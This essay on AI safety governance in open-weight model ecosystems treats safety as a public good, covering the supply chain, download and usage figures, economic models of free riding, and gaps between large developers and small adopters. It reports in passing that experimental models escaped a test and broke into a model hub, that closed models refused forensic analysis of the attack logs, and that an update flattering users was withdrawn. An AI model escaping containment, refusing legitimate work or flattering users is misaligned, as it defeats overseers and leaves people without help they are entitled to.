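# Safety governance in open-source AI ecosystems: AI safety as a public good

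## Open models, the people who build on them, and public goods

An open AI model is one that its developer releases for anyone to download, run and change. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers send requests to it over the internet. One company can test a closed model, watch how people use it and fix problems. With an open model, that work is spread among the people and organizations that train it, host its files, adapt it and build products on it. Many of them are small and short of safety capacity, meaning the staff, skills, tools, data, computing power and information needed to find and reduce a system's risks. One proposed remedy is to treat safety as a public good. Economists define a public good as something, such as street lighting, that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others.

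### What a release contains

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A comparatively short program splits text into tokens, units about the size of a short word. It combines the tokens with the weights through many multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, the developer adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well, then trains it further to answer questions usefully and refuse some of them. The refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior, so anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals.

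When training ends, a model's weights are a file. Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has about 27 billion weights. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, they take up about 54 gigabytes. Hobbyists routinely round the weights to shrink the file to a quarter of that size, which is called quantization, so the model fits on one good graphics card.

The developer of a closed model keeps its trained weights private. An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download, run and modify. A fully open model also comes with information about its training data and the code that produced the model. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of the open-model developer Reflection compares using a closed model to renting and using an open-weight model to owning. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because an adopter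 with only the weights can run the model and test its behaviour but can't look up whether its medical answers come from textbooks or web forums. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) describes the problem as the original developer's decisions becoming the defaults for everyone downstream.

Fully open releases are rare. In August 2026, Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases for its recurring survey, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and found none that came with the data information the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Exceptions outside that group include a Swiss model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its data and training code.

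In everyday speech "open source AI" covers both kinds. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They found purists who hold the term to a strict standard and pragmatists who welcome any release they can use.

### From the developer to the caller

An imaginary five-person company runs a health advice line. People call or type in with a symptom, and an AI system handles the simple questions and passes the others to a nurse. Five people cannot train a language model from scratch, so the company takes an open-weight one, Qwen3.8-27B (a real model), and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on the company's own examples, in this case a few thousand good answers to callers' questions. After a 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub, the non-profit Partnership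 on AI mapped the route that such a model takes, and its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* names the main roles along the way.

The upstream developer, in this case Alibaba, knows the most about the model. It chose the training data, ran the first tests, and decides what to publish about them. It can change anything before release. Afterwards it can publish advice or a better version, but it sees little more than download counts and what users choose to report.

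Alibaba puts the files on a model hub, a platform that stores and distributes models. Hugging Face is the leading hub. The hub's operator sees who uploads what and how often people download it, and can take a page down or make users accept terms before downloading. It can't control copies that people have already downloaded. Partnership on AI notes that a hub that runs models for users on its own machines can also monitor use, much as the maker of an app can.

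Next, an adapter with no connection to Alibaba may shrink the file so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or retrain it for medical conversation, and upload the result under a new name. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the share of downloads going to independent developers' models rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Adapters can alter every weight, and some use that freedom to remove a model's refusals, which Lee and colleagues list among the known drawbacks of open release. But adapters can see only what Alibaba chose to publish.

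The health line is the deploying company, and it also adapts the model somewhat. Anyone who adapts a released model or builds it into a product is a downstream adopter. If the health line runs the model on its own server, it is the only business in the chain that sees the conversations. It writes the standing instructions, adds filters and decides which calls go to the nurse. These choices matter a lot. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), observes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that two developers can turn the same open model into a scam-call operation or a nurse-advice hotline, and that the software around the model makes the difference. The health line's decisions affect the caller most directly, but it knows the least of any party in the chain about how the model was made.

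The caller sees the answer but usually not the name of the model that produced it. If the answer is bad, the caller can complain only to the health line, not to anyone further up the supply chain.

If the line gives a parent the wrong dose of a children's medicine, the error might come from Alibaba's training data, the rounding of the weights, one of the company's own examples or a missing filter, and no single party can inspect all four. Partnership on AI warns that this can leave no one taking responsibility. The chain is also not always linear, since some steps repeat, others never happen, and one firm may fill several roles.

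### When the developer keeps the weights

If the company had built on a closed model instead, every caller's question would have passed through the developer's own service. The developer could look for patterns of misuse across all its customers and cut off a customer's access. It could also fix a faulty safeguard (any measure, inside the model or around it, that makes harm less likely) for everyone the same evening.

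None of this applies to a downloaded file. The release of an open-weight model is permanent, so correcting the model means releasing a new file while the old one keeps working. The health line has to hear about the new version, download it, redo the fine-tuning and test the result. If nobody there has the time, callers keep talking to the old model.

The developer's control also has disadvantages for the customer. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for about 20 days in June 2026 after a US export-control order, and the organisations that depended on them could do nothing about it. A month later, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Kostanyan's essay for the World Economic Forum, leading closed models refused to analyse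 the attack logs because their safeguards mistook the forensic work for hacking, so Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

Krikorian goes further and doubts that the power to withdraw access protects the public much at all. He argues that this power rests on a contract, so it reaches only a lab's own customers, and the people one worries about can use other models. This is a good argument about determined wrongdoers, but it is much weaker for the health line, whose operators mean no harm and would welcome the developer's monitoring and overnight fixes.

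In a common arrangement between these two, a company pays a hosting firm to run an open model and sends requests over the internet, as it would with a closed one. The host can monitor and intervene, but only until the customer moves to another host or to its own hardware.

### How large the open ecosystem is

Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models and a million datasets at the end of November 2026, according to a summary of its fall report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). The company's summer figures, which the financial site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), show that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. In an earlier count by Hugging Face, the top 200 models accounted for about half of downloads. Checking 200 models would therefore cover about half of what people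 download. Covering nearly all of it would take far more work, because 1.5% of the hub is some 44,000 models.

Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one downloaded file can serve one hobbyist or a million users. The best running count of use comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from dozens of developers. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that their share on a similar gateway at the software company Vercel was 56% in August, their first month with a majority there.

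These shares are an imperfect measure of overall use. Software agents, which call a model repeatedly to finish one task, accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but only 21% of its requests, so counting tokens gives them great weight. People who use a gateway also like to shop around. By contrast, the World Economic Forum essay cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers accounted for roughly 88% of large American firms' use through paid interfaces. None of these counts include models that companies run on their own servers, such as the health line's.

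The most widely circulated figure for open models' share of revenue, 4%, is out of date. When Mozilla launched its survey in July 2026, it announced that open models did a third of the work and earned 4% of the money, but the two figures come from different periods. Shrivastava dates the 4% to May through September 2025, when open models had about a fifth of use. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, written by one of the researchers behind the figure, likewise gives closed models 80% of use and 96% of revenue. Those data also came from OpenRouter, which by late 2026 put closed models at nearly three-quarters of spending. Open models' share had therefore risen to a little over a quarter, which was still small given that they handled more than three-quarters of the tokens.

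Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 of the main ones, find that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have widened their lead since. In early December 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* were Chinese, from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax. The others came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. Other people have derived more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, more than from any other family. According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face found that most US open models above 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones.

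Open models are easier to adopt than to deploy. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models, but only 51% had deployed them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so quality is not the main obstacle. When asked about their difficulties, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance, 22% named a lack of specialised support, and 18% named evaluating models.

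### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods into four kinds by asking whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the provider can keep people out.

| Kind of good | Does use leave less for others? | Can the provider keep people out? | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Yes | Yes | A sandwich | An hour on a rented graphics processor |
| Club | No | Yes | A subscription television channel | A database of known attacks that only member companies can read |
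| Common | Yes | No | Fish in the open sea | The time of volunteers who answer anyone's questions about a free software tool |
| Public | No | No | Street lighting | A safety test that its makers have published for anyone to run |

Released weights are close to a public good. The health line can download them without leaving any less for the next company, and although a licence or a sign-up page can keep some people out at first, it can't once copies circulate. But using the weights also takes scarce resources, such as processor hours, an engineer's week and a nurse's time to read through the answers.

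The kind of good something is depends partly on who has access to it. A set of test questions about drug doses is a club good while three large developers share it only among themselves, and it becomes a public good when they post it publicly. The proposal to treat safety as a public good is largely a proposal to make resources like this public deliberately, with someone paying for it.

Free riding means benefiting from what others provide without contributing to it. Because nobody can exclude non-contributors from a public good, each party has a reason to wait for others to contribute, and the good may end up scarce or missing even though everyone wants it.

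The health line free rides on Alibaba's training run, which is fine because Alibaba released the model for others to use. The problem is upkeep. The Open Source Initiative points out that low prices benefit adopters but may leave the maintainers of popular models with too little money to sustain them. Some developers have other reasons to give models away. Nvidia and AMD tune theirs to their own chips, so a popular model also advertises their hardware. Chinese companies, in Mozilla's view, gain a worldwide base of developers who depend on them. These benefits can justify paying to train a model, but they give a developer much less reason to pay for testing how it behaves on a health line the developer has never heard of.

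## Which parts of AI safety are public goods

Whether AI safety is a public good depends on which part of it someone has in mind. A published test of how well models answer questions about children's medicine fits the definition, but the time of the engineer who runs it does not, because she can't spend the same hour working for two companies. Between July and September 2024, four groups of experts applied the phrase "public good" to AI, and they did not all mean the same thing by it.

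### The 2024 statements

The earliest of the four documents was a Chinese working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) compares it with the three later ones and interprets the good it describes as mainly the ability to govern AI. One country can copy another's rules and learn from its mistakes without leaving the other worse off.

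In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They warned that losing control of very capable AI systems, or using them maliciously, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Because these risks are global, they argued in their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the world has to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". They asked states to draw up emergency plans together and called for independent research on checking developers' claims. They also wanted developers of the most capable models to present a safety case, an analysis that would convince other scientists that the system's design is safe. The scientists based their argument on a danger that no country can escape alone, which suggests that the public good is protection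 from catastrophe. Blomquist and colleagues instead take the good to be the safety protocols and verification methods, but on this reading those are ways of producing the protection.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published its final report the same month. It used the phrase for pooled scientific knowledge, which countries would otherwise gather separately, often duplicating each other's work. It also proposed a network for building expertise and a fund to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't.

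Twenty-one researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Bengio, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) on 22 September after a UN meeting in New York, according to Mila (2024), the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. They committed themselves to "fostering AI as a global public good", which describes AI itself, not its safety, as the good. Blomquist and colleagues summarize the declaration as being about scientific knowledge, which fits its title and several of its ten points, but not the point that contains the phrase.

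Making AI itself a public good can conflict with making it safe. Someone who wants AI to be a public good has a reason to release capable models to everyone. The IDAIS scientists want states, in the longer term, to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe, and nobody can recall a model after releasing its weights. Bengio took part in both efforts. It is consistent to want safe systems shared and dangerous ones withheld, but someone then has to decide which systems are too dangerous to share.

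The broad meaning has stayed in use. China's premier, Li Qiang, said at the July 2025 World AI Conference that AI should be an international public good, according to *Special Edition* by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, summarizes a talk in which Bengio used the phrase in another sense. He said that the world must manage advanced AI as a global public good and not leave it to markets and national rivalry. This view concerns who should control AI and doesn't depend on whether AI meets the economists' definition. A later summit in New Delhi came closer to the narrow meaning. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, the participants referred to a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons" for technical resources and best practices.

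In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues looked for a public good that could do for AI policy what clean air does for environmental policy. They found several candidates, including controllable AI systems, shared safety knowledge and people's ability to make meaningful choices, but did not pick one. More usefully, they separated the good from the tools that produce it. Clean air is a public good, but a factory has to buy the filter for its chimney. Similarly, everyone benefits if AI systems stay under control, but the tests, staff and computers that help control them may be scarce or closed to outsiders.

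### Sorting the parts

The table below sorts eight parts of AI safety into the four kinds of goods. A guard model checks another model's inputs or outputs against a safety policy. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers.

| Part of AI safety | Does use leave less for others? | Can the provider keep people out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of catastrophe | No | No | Public |
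| Published research | No | No | Public |
| Released guard model weights | No | Not once copies circulate | Public |
| Published benchmark | Reading it doesn't, training on it does | No | Public at first, then closer to common |
| Secret test set | No, while it stays secret | Yes | Club |
| Incident data | No | Yes, until someone publishes it | Club or public |
| Expert staff | Yes | Yes | Private |
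| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |

A lower risk of catastrophe is the clearest public good in AI safety. Making it harder to start an epidemic with AI protects everyone, including people who paid nothing toward the effort. Much everyday safety, by contrast, benefits particular users and companies. When the health line's system gives a parent the right dose, the family benefits and the company keeps the caller's trust. The company therefore already has a commercial reason to get the dose right, but it lacks the means to do so.

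Published research and guard models can supply some of those means for free. Firms can hold findings back for a while through patents or secrecy, but Blomquist and colleagues note that researchers in the field have usually published openly and that results tend to spread. Even so, free research and models are hard to use without staff and computing power. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) describes weights whose licence lets anyone modify them, although most people could never afford the computing power to do it. Guard models present the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The health line can download one for free, but then has to run a second model on every call.

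Some resources become less useful when they are published. A benchmark measures a model's abilities only if the model has not already learned the answers. Once the questions are on the web, they can end up in the training data of later models, either by accident or because a developer wants a better score. A model may then do well by recalling answers, so its score is a poor guide to how it would handle a question it has never seen. Each developer that trains on the questions makes the benchmark less useful for all the others.

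The keeper of a secret test set avoids this by running the questions privately and publishing only the scores. This works well for open-weight models because the keeper can download the weights and run the test on its own machines. Testing a closed model normally requires sending the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them.

Records of attacks are risky to publish because attackers can read them too. Suppose someone finds a prompt that makes the health line's system ignore its instructions. Other companies that use the same model need to know about it quickly, but publishing it would also help anyone who wants to abuse their services. Secrecy offers much less protection against someone who runs the model at home and can retrain it. Incident reports may also contain callers' private details. Vetted companies can share full reports with each other and publish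 versions without the dangerous or private parts. *Enhancing International Collaboration To Improve Open-Source AI Safety and Security* (Center for Data Innovation, 2024) recommends consistent reporting rules across countries and institutions, which would at least make the published versions comparable.

Access to models can also work like a club. One idea from a Singapore workshop that Concordia AI held with the AI Verify Foundation was to keep a list of vetted users who may access models with certain kinds of knowledge. This is possible only while the developer alone holds the weights.

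The five-person health line would probably not get into a club. It has no security team and no attack data to trade, so large developers would gain little by admitting it, even though it may need the information more than they do. A club helps such a company only through what it releases to non-members, such as test scores or a repaired guard model.

### Three ways contributions combine

How safe people are also depends on how the efforts of different parties combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian studies this for computer systems, whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. He takes three rules from earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer and illustrates them with the walls of a city. Let g be what each party contributes and G the level of protection that everyone gets.

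- **Sum, G = Σg.** One wall protects the city, and its strength depends on the builders' total effort.
- **Weakest link, G = min g.** The wall is uneven, and its lowest point decides whether it holds.
- **Best shot, G = max g.** There are several walls, and only the highest one matters.

In Varian's model, each party benefits if the system works, bears the cost of its own effort, and chooses that effort selfishly. Under the sum and best-shot rules, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, no party gains by free riding, because a party that does nothing brings the level down to zero for itself too. But no party gains by exceeding the lowest contribution either, so the party with the least to gain relative to its costs limits the level for everyone. The group can also settle below that limit, because extra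 effort by one party is wasted if all the others are doing little.

Experiments broadly support this. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. However, their participants contributed in turn, and Varian shows that this lets a weakest-link group reach the best outcome it can sustain, because each party can see what the one before it did. AI developers can rarely see one another's efforts so clearly. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, prove that when each party's costs are known only to itself, even the best outcome a weakest-link group can sustain is inefficient. The size of the AI ecosystem, with its millions of models, is also discouraging. Varian finds that if costs differ between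 parties, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs.

Suppose five developers have each released a model, and their safeguards block 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 of harmful requests. The next table compares two ways to improve on this.

| | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
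| A leader improves from 0.9 to 1.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| The last developer improves from 0.2 to 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

For accidents, the right measure is something like the sum, namely the models' average protection weighted by how many people use each one. A parent who phones the health line gets whatever model the company chose and does not look for a worse one. If the five models have 40%, 30%, 20%, 9% and 1% of users, the average protection is about 0.86, and the bad model hardly affects it.

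Someone who wants help with a crime and picks one of the five models at random has a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards on a given request, but someone who knows which model is weakest can choose it and have an 80% chance. The two excellent developers' safeguards do nothing to stop this person. Even the minimum block rate of 20% slightly overstates the protection, because the misuser can try all five models. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them block the request is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 9%, so the misuser succeeds 91% of the time. In practice, a request that defeats one safeguard often defeats others, which would put the misuser's chance of success between 80% and 91%.

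This assumes that the model with the lowest score is capable enough to be misused. A hacker gains little from a model that complies with requests but can't write working attack code. The relevant minimum is therefore the lowest score among the models capable enough for a particular misuse. If the fifth model isn't capable enough, the minimum rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The minimum can differ by task, because a small model can write a convincing scam email but may be no help with a difficult break-in. Holding every hobbyist's model to the standard of the most capable ones would therefore waste effort, but regulating only the leading developers would miss any capable model from a careless developer outside that group.

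Open releases are permanent, which makes the weakest-link problem worse, because a careful sixth release doesn't withdraw the fifth. For any task that an existing open-weight model can do, later developers can lower the minimum but can't raise it. They have more influence over tasks that no released model can do yet. By the same logic, another model with a score of 0.2 and no new abilities adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

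Varian also adds an attacker to his model. The outcome depends on the ratio of each side's cost of effort to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker from trying. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps attacking anyway. A small company with expensive expertise and modest revenue could easily have a higher ratio than its attacker.

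Safety research follows the best-shot rule more closely. If one team finds and publishes a much better way to make models resist manipulation, weaker attempts elsewhere no longer matter much. Blomquist and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating resources on a few hard technical problems, while spreading basic monitoring to wherever people develop or deploy AI. For shared standards they recommend wide participation, since developers could otherwise move to countries with looser standards. Two of these rules can apply to the same safeguard. Releasing the best available guard model is a best-shot contribution, but the model protects the health line's callers only if the health line installs it.

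### Objections

Blomquist and colleagues themselves worry that the public-good frame could spread responsibility too thinly. People now tend to hold leading developers and governments responsible for AI safety, which at least makes clear who should act. If everyone is responsible, a leading developer can shift its responsibility to others. Companies might also do less safety research if others expect them to pay for it and share the results. Blomquist and colleagues propose starting with local and national rules, as governments did with nuclear power and aviation, and keeping clear duties at every level.

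A further answer from Varian's model is that a good can be public without everyone owing the same contribution. In his sum case, the efficient fine for a failure falls on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Alibaba can correct a faulty refusal once, while its adopters would have to correct it thousands of times. In the weakest-link case, one party's effort can't replace another's, so Varian turns to a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and anyone who falls below it pays for the failure. Alibaba would then be responsible for the model, and the health line for its own filter. This assumes that the court can tell who fell short, which is hard when no single party can inspect every possible cause of a wrong dose. Still, the objection seems to me stronger against vague statements than against the economics.

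Safety work can also make models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which could help people both oversee AI systems and build more powerful ones, so a government may keep such findings from its rivals. A company may also label ordinary product improvements as safety work. Blomquist and colleagues reply that some safety work, such as tools for detecting harmful content, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms, is easy to separate out and share. For the rest, they suggest trusted intermediaries or partial disclosure.

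That reply only partly works, because the boundary between the two groups is blurry. The paper lists evaluation frameworks as safe but puts those that need sophisticated AI reasoning in the other group. Still, the objection applies mostly to advanced research. The health line needs a drug-dose test, a filter and someone to tell it about known faults, and sharing these would barely help anyone build a more powerful model.

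The hardest objection to answer is about unequal power, since a few countries and companies build the most advanced AI while the consequences reach everyone. Blomquist and colleagues point to critics of climate agreements, who argue that treating a problem as a matter of global public goods can impose equal duties even when some countries did far more to cause it. Poorer countries may fear that safety requirements written elsewhere will slow their own development. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which gives all countries duties but not the same ones. Something similar could work for AI, but it would not by itself give poorer countries a say in what counts as safe. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, thinks that only disinterested scientists have the moral weight to correct the imbalance between cautious researchers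 and the companies racing ahead. These scientists may be able to bring people to a meeting in Venice, but they would also need money for staff and computers.

Paris and Rismani show how the imbalance can persist even when everything is free. They imagine an organization that releases a language model for a minority dialect, with its weights, code and data, under a permissive licence. The speakers may still be unable to adapt it if they lack money or training, if the technical discussions never take place in their dialect, or if they don't know that they are allowed to change the model. Later they may lack the staff to maintain it without the developer's help. Similarly, anyone can use a free safety test that exists only in English and Chinese, but a health line in Senegal can't use it to check whether its system gives safe answers in Wolof.

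## What large developers can do for safety that downstream adopters cannot

A company can download a free safety test in minutes, but someone then has to decide whether it is the right test, run it, read the answers and fix what is wrong. Large developers employ whole teams for this work, while the five people at the health line would have to do it on top of running their service.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of what developers do for safety. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents on nine developers up to 3 June 2026 and sent each a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the evidence. Developers have since replaced some of the models in the index, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the testing behind them is a good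 guide to what a well-staffed developer can do.

The survey asked how many technical staff work mainly on safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, gave a figure. It reported ten or more people in its safety center, at least twice the health line's entire workforce.

| Kind of safety work | A leading laboratory | The health line |
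|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Specialists in weapons, biology and hacking | A nurse who knows what callers ask |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Unpublished questions and experts to compare the model with | Neither, and little need for most of these tests |
| Red-teaming | Its own attackers and outside firms | Spare hours, but full access to the weights |
| Training-time safeguards | Control over the data and every stage of training | A last round of fine-tuning |
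| Live monitoring | Automated review across many customers | Its own calls, which staff review by hand |
| Incident response | Engineers on call who can change the model | A switch that sends every call to the nurse |
| Documentation | Full knowledge of how it made the model | Whatever Alibaba published, plus a record of its own changes |

### Testing a model before release

Threat assessment means deciding which harms a model could make possible and which test results should lead to stronger protection. Anthropic, for example, separates help with known biological and chemical weapons from help with inventing new ones. It decided that Opus 4.7 needed strong protections because the model might help with known weapons, but judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new ones.

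The health line can leave testing for weapons risks to Alibaba, since putting a model on a telephone line doesn't make it better at designing a virus. The health line's own risks include a wrong dose, a missed emergency, a leaked medical detail and a cheerful reply to a suicidal caller. A nurse could list these risks quickly, and probably better than Anthropic's weapons experts could.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do what people fear. OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 three questions about each of 52 laboratory procedures and compared its answers with those of twelve scientists with doctorates. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. To test hacking, OpenAI had the model attack 15 simulated networks, with 16 attempts at each. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Opus 4.7 for help with weapons. Such tests are beyond a small company mostly because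 they need experts to write the questions, answer them for comparison and judge the results.

People are also the expensive part of the test that the health line does need. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in a thousand is dangerous, it must check about 3,000 answers and find no dangerous ones. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the chance of finding none in n answers would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at about n = 3,000. In the r/LocalLLaMA discussions that Lee and colleagues studied, one member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity. At that rate, the electricity for 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost less than a cent, or less than a dollar if the company's model used a hundred times as much power. But a nurse who spends two minutes on each answer needs 100 hours to check them all, and if she finds a dangerous one, the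 company has to fix the problem and start again.

The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble future calls and that the nurse catches every mistake. Large developers face a similar problem. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare testing a language model with testing ordinary software. The number of routes through a program grows so fast that testers can try only a small share of them and have to guess how errors are distributed among the rest. Large developers can therefore afford to gather much better evidence than the health line can, but they still can't guarantee that a model is safe.

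Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. Laboratories often do this on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. Meta named eight outside organizations that worked on the safety of its Muse Spark model. Their work covered jailbreaks, deception, hacking and biology.

The health line has more access to its model than many professional testers get. OpenAI and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that the most they gave any outside tester was an online connection to a version without filters or refusal training. Google DeepMind turned off the filters for its testers but left the model's trained refusals in place. The health line has the weights, so it can examine them and query the model as often as it likes without Alibaba watching, but it has nobody who would know what to look for.

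The developer controls almost all the safeguards built in during training. In the usual method, people rank alternative answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. A developer can also try to limit particular skills, as Anthropic did when it experimented with limiting Opus 4.7's hacking skills during training. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers make important safety choices as early as the selection of training data, which means that much of the design is fixed by the time they release the weights. The health line can train the released model further on its few thousand example answers, but this may weaken the refusals that Alibaba trained in.

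### Watching and repairing it afterwards

Large developers can find rare failures much more easily because they have more conversations to examine. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 leads to a dangerous answer because of some odd wording. A health line that takes 100 calls a day would encounter the problem about once every three months, and its staff could easily take it for a fluke. A developer with ten million conversations a day would encounter it a thousand times a day and could work out the pattern.

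A hundred small companies using the same model could find the pattern together, but Tan and colleagues observe that records of use usually stay inside each company, so the failures they record don't help improve open models. Privacy is a good reason for some of this separation. A member of r/LocalLLaMA who used language models in therapy ran them locally to protect patients' privacy. The health line may have chosen an open model for the same reason. If so, it protects its callers' privacy but gives up Alibaba's help with monitoring.

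Developers also have more ways to respond once they find a fault. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 after finding that it flattered users too much. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, has held a live emergency drill in the past year and keeps staff on duty around the clock. These measures do not affect copies of Z.ai's GLM models running on other people's servers.

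The health line's emergency plan is to turn off the AI system and send every call to the nurse. This is cruder but may be faster, and callers will then face long queues.

The amount of safety documentation varies widely, even among large developers. Meta's safety report on Muse Spark has about 56 pages on chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, while xAI's document on Grok 4.1 covers its biology, chemistry and hacking tests in two pages. A good record of the health line's system might fit on a few pages.

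### Adopters' lack of staff and tools

Downstream adopters can lack money, information and upstream testing, and fixing one of these shortages may not fix the others. If a donor gave the health line ten engineers, they could run the dose test every week and build a proper monitoring system, but they couldn't find out what Alibaba had trained the model on unless Alibaba disclosed it. And if Alibaba had never tested the model for some danger, disclosure would only confirm that no result exists.

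The evidence on adopters' resources is thin. Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written on r/LocalLLaMA between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, picked the most discussed posts in 23 relevant topics, and read 134 posts and 2,270 comments closely. One researcher labelled all the passages by theme and discussed the labelling with the others.

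Researchers found that volunteers often shared compressed models without standard quality tests, so users couldn't tell how much worse a 4-bit version was than the original. People who built systems that look up documents before answering also tended to share them without any measure of accuracy. Community members complained about scattered code, complicated installation and the cost of hardware. Similarly, respondents to Mozilla's developer survey named evaluation and specialized support among their difficulties.

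The forum's members also showed that small contributors can pool resources. The creator of a model called WizardVicunaLM couldn't afford to train larger versions, so other members donated computing power and trained them at three sizes. Members also combined their test results for four levels of compression. But they were testing whether the models worked well, and a compressed model can score well on general questions while getting worse at refusing dangerous ones.

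Some members didn't want more safeguards. They saw built-in filters as paternalistic, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Extra staff or better tools would not change the minds of adopters who hold this view.

Posts on a forum for enthusiasts are weak evidence about hospitals, banks or five-person companies, and the sample favors the most popular arguments. The study also doesn't measure how many adopters test for safety, how many hours they spend on it or how often they find a problem, so it can't show how large the shortage is.

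### What adopters don't know about their model

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average was 41 points, down 17 from a year earlier. Some of the drop may be because the researchers added new questions and made several old ones harder. But companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

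Developers that release weights may disclose little else. The five open-weight developers scored higher as a group than the eight closed ones, but Alibaba scored 26, DeepSeek scored 32, and Meta also finished in the bottom half. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, scored 95. The scores for Alibaba and DeepSeek may be slightly too low, because neither company submitted a report. The researchers gathered the information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

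Five leading laboratories, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle of the index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests this may be because large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Developers that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, scored considerably higher than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. A company that downloads a model for free has no such bargaining power.

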